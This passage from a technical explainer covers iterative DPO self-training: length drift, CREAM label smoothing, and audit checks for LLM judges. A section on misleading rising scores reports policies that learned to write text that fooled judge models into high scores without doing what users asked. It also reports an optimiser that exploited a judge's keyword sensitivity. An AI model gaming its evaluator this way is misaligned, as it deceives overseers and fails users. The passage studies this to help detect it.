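| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 34.0% | 21.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 30.6% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the old rejected responses. With those alone, four rounds brought Llama-3.1-8B to 25.7%, a gain of 5.8 of the total 8.0 points. The future model added the other 2.2 points, which is not much more than the benchmark's sampling error.

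A drawback of rejecting an old model's responses is that the policy can lower its loss by moving further from that model in any respect, including length. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 1,324 to 2,063 characters in two rounds, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the ordinary loop. The problem was clearest when AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, scored the responses. In the second round of that run, the raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%, close to the ordinary loop's final 19.6% with the same judge.

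Restarting every round from the initial model may limit this kind of drift. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also took chosen responses from the latest model and rejected ones from the initial model. With a restart each round, DPO did not amplify misanthropy or a second personality trait.

### CREAM

CREAM leaves the candidates alone and softens the labels instead. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, designed it for models of about 7 billion parameters, which score responses poorly when asked for a written judgment. The model instead ranks five candidates by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference. The previous round's model ranks the same five, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the rankings match:

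$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},\qquad C=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose the current model ranks five answers as A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them as B, A, C, E, D. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite order, so $\tau=0.6$ and the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts, pairs the highest-ranked response with the lowest, and trains on

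$$C\,\ell(m)+(1-C)\,\ell(-m),$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss. This is label smoothing with an assumed error rate of $1-C$. The aim is to learn less from pairs on which the two models disagree, but because $C$ is an average, every pair in a round gets the same smoothing.

The next table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. Accuracy started at 80.2% after SFT. The ordinary loop here also ranks responses by implicit reward, so loops that use written scores may not collapse in the same way.

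| DPO round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

CREAM was much better at preventing damage than at producing good labels. With the weaker Llama-2, two rounds of the ordinary loop lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%. CREAM instead raised it to 50.5%, and an external reward model with access to the tests' training labels raised it to 59.4%.

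In the first round, $C$ averaged 0.39, and below 0.5 the loss favours the reversed label. Learning stops at a margin of $\ln(0.39/0.61)=-0.45$, so the policy learns to prefer the response it had ranked lower. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. The low $C$ partly reflects a comparison of two different measures, because CREAM has no earlier round to compare with and uses the initial model's plain log-probability as the second ranking.

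From the second round on, $C$ was between 0.81 and 0.92, which implies error rates of 8% to 19%. Yet the model ranked at least 30% of pairs incorrectly. The difference comes largely from mistakes that two successive models share.

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in Qu and colleagues' single-round tests. It may be more useful in a loop, where limiting how far each round moves the model also limits the errors carried into the next, though it doesn't remove them. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with CREAM on the safety task, its share of safe answers still fell from 88.6% to 56.4%, compared with a fall to 45.4% in the ordinary loop.

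### When a rising score is misleading

A developer who watches only the judge's scores may see steady progress while the answers get worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as a separate gold-standard judge. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with reinforcement learning. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

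Nearly all the policies eventually earned almost the maximum score from the judge that trained them. With non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write text that misled judges into giving high scores but didn't do what the user had asked. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this pattern didn't help. The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, which, like the gold-standard judge, comes from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 preferred one 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

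The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set gave little indication of how the policies they trained would fail. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold-standard judge (where 100 is perfect) and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but their policies failed in different ways. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and may have learned to miss the same flaws it does. When the researchers left out this training, the policies' gold-standard scores fell as policy training went on, as they had with non-reasoning judges.

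The experiment used reinforcement learning, which queries the judge far more often than a few rounds of DPO, so a DPO loop will probably take longer to find such weaknesses. The problem also occurs with other optimisation methods. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised an agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting the judge's sensitivity to keywords. The researchers then tried to improve a judge of code quality against 54 expert-labelled repositories. Four rounds of refining its scoring instructions didn't help, and the only gain came from changing the order in which the judge wrote the parts of its output.

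### Checks before and between rounds

A developer needs two sets of test data. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses shows whether the judge has changed, because the responses stay the same. A fresh sample of the pairs selected for training shows how accurate the labels are for the policy's current responses. The thresholds in the table are judgments about when to investigate, and no experiment has established them.

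| Check | What it detects | Reading that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out gold labels | Wrong labels of every kind | Flip rate above 30%, or a clear rise since the last round |
| Verdicts that change when the order is swapped | Position bias and guessing | More than 20% of pairs |
| Tie rate | Candidates too alike, or scores near the top of the scale | Twice the rate in the first round |
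| Mean and spread of scores on the fixed set | A judge growing more lenient or less discriminating | Mean up by 0.3 on a five-point scale, or spread down by a quarter |
| Length of chosen minus rejected responses | Preference for length | Gap more than 10% of average length beyond what gold labels give |
| Share of chosen responses from each source | Self-preference or a preference for one model's style | More than 10 points above the share under gold labels |
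| Agreement with a judge from another family | Errors specific to one judge | A fall of 5 points since the last round |

The swap check applies only to pairwise judges. Its threshold is slightly above the median judge's rate on hard pairs in Norman and colleagues' study.

Scores on the fixed set would have revealed the score inflation in Meta-Rewarding. Scores on new responses can also rise because the answers are better, so they couldn't have shown it.

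Length and source also need to be compared with gold labels, because better responses may really be longer and one model may really be better than another. The source check can't be used when all responses in the pool come from the same source. When pairs use old rejected responses, the developer can instead track how many of them come from the initial model. If nearly all do, training on the pairs may mainly teach the policy to avoid writing like the initial model.

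It is practical to run a second judge on every pair, but agreement between two judges doesn't mean that either is right, as the GPT-4.1 result shows. The developer should therefore also read a few dozen of the policy's answers each round, including the highest-scoring ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends looking at examples with extreme rewards.

Another check uses log-probabilities that DPO training already computes. If the chosen responses' average log-probability has fallen below the reference model's, the policy may be losing good behaviour even while the margin grows. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found this check a better guide to choosing a model version than either the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

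### A worked audit

Suppose a developer draws 200 pairs at random from those selected for the next round. Experts compare the two responses without knowing which one the judge chose, and they disagree with the judge on 50. The estimated flip rate is 25%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{200}}=0.031.$$

Two standard errors are about 6 points, so the true rate is probably between 19% and 31%. This range assumes the experts are always right. If they are wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the judge, the formula for an imperfect checker gives a flip rate of 19%.

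Smaller audits can still reveal large changes. When Zhu and colleagues estimated a judge's agreement with gold labels, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 4.3 points with 32 labels and 1.1 to 1.7 points with 256. Simple random sampling would give larger errors, of 1.8 to 2.7 points with 256 labels, so the formula is a better guide than these figures for planning an audit.

Next, the developer checks whether the errors follow a feature such as length:

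| | Pairs | Wrong | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 130 | 43 | 33% |
| Chosen response is shorter | 70 | 7 | 10% |

The difference of 23 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge chose the longer response in 130 pairs, while the experts chose it in only 94 (87 of those 130, plus 7 in which the judge chose the shorter one). Training on these labels would make the policy's answers longer, and a robust loss wouldn't prevent that. The developer should change the judge's instructions or the selection rule and then audit a new sample, because the old one guided the changes and can't test them independently.

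Suppose the developer trains anyway, and experts find 62 wrong labels among 200 pairs from the next round. The flip rate has risen from 25% to 31%, but the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it could be chance. Each audit would need about 450 pairs for a rise of that size to reach two standard errors. With 200, the developer can rule out a severe drop in label quality but can't distinguish a slow decline from noise in a single round, so it makes sense to keep every round's model and audit results and look for a trend.
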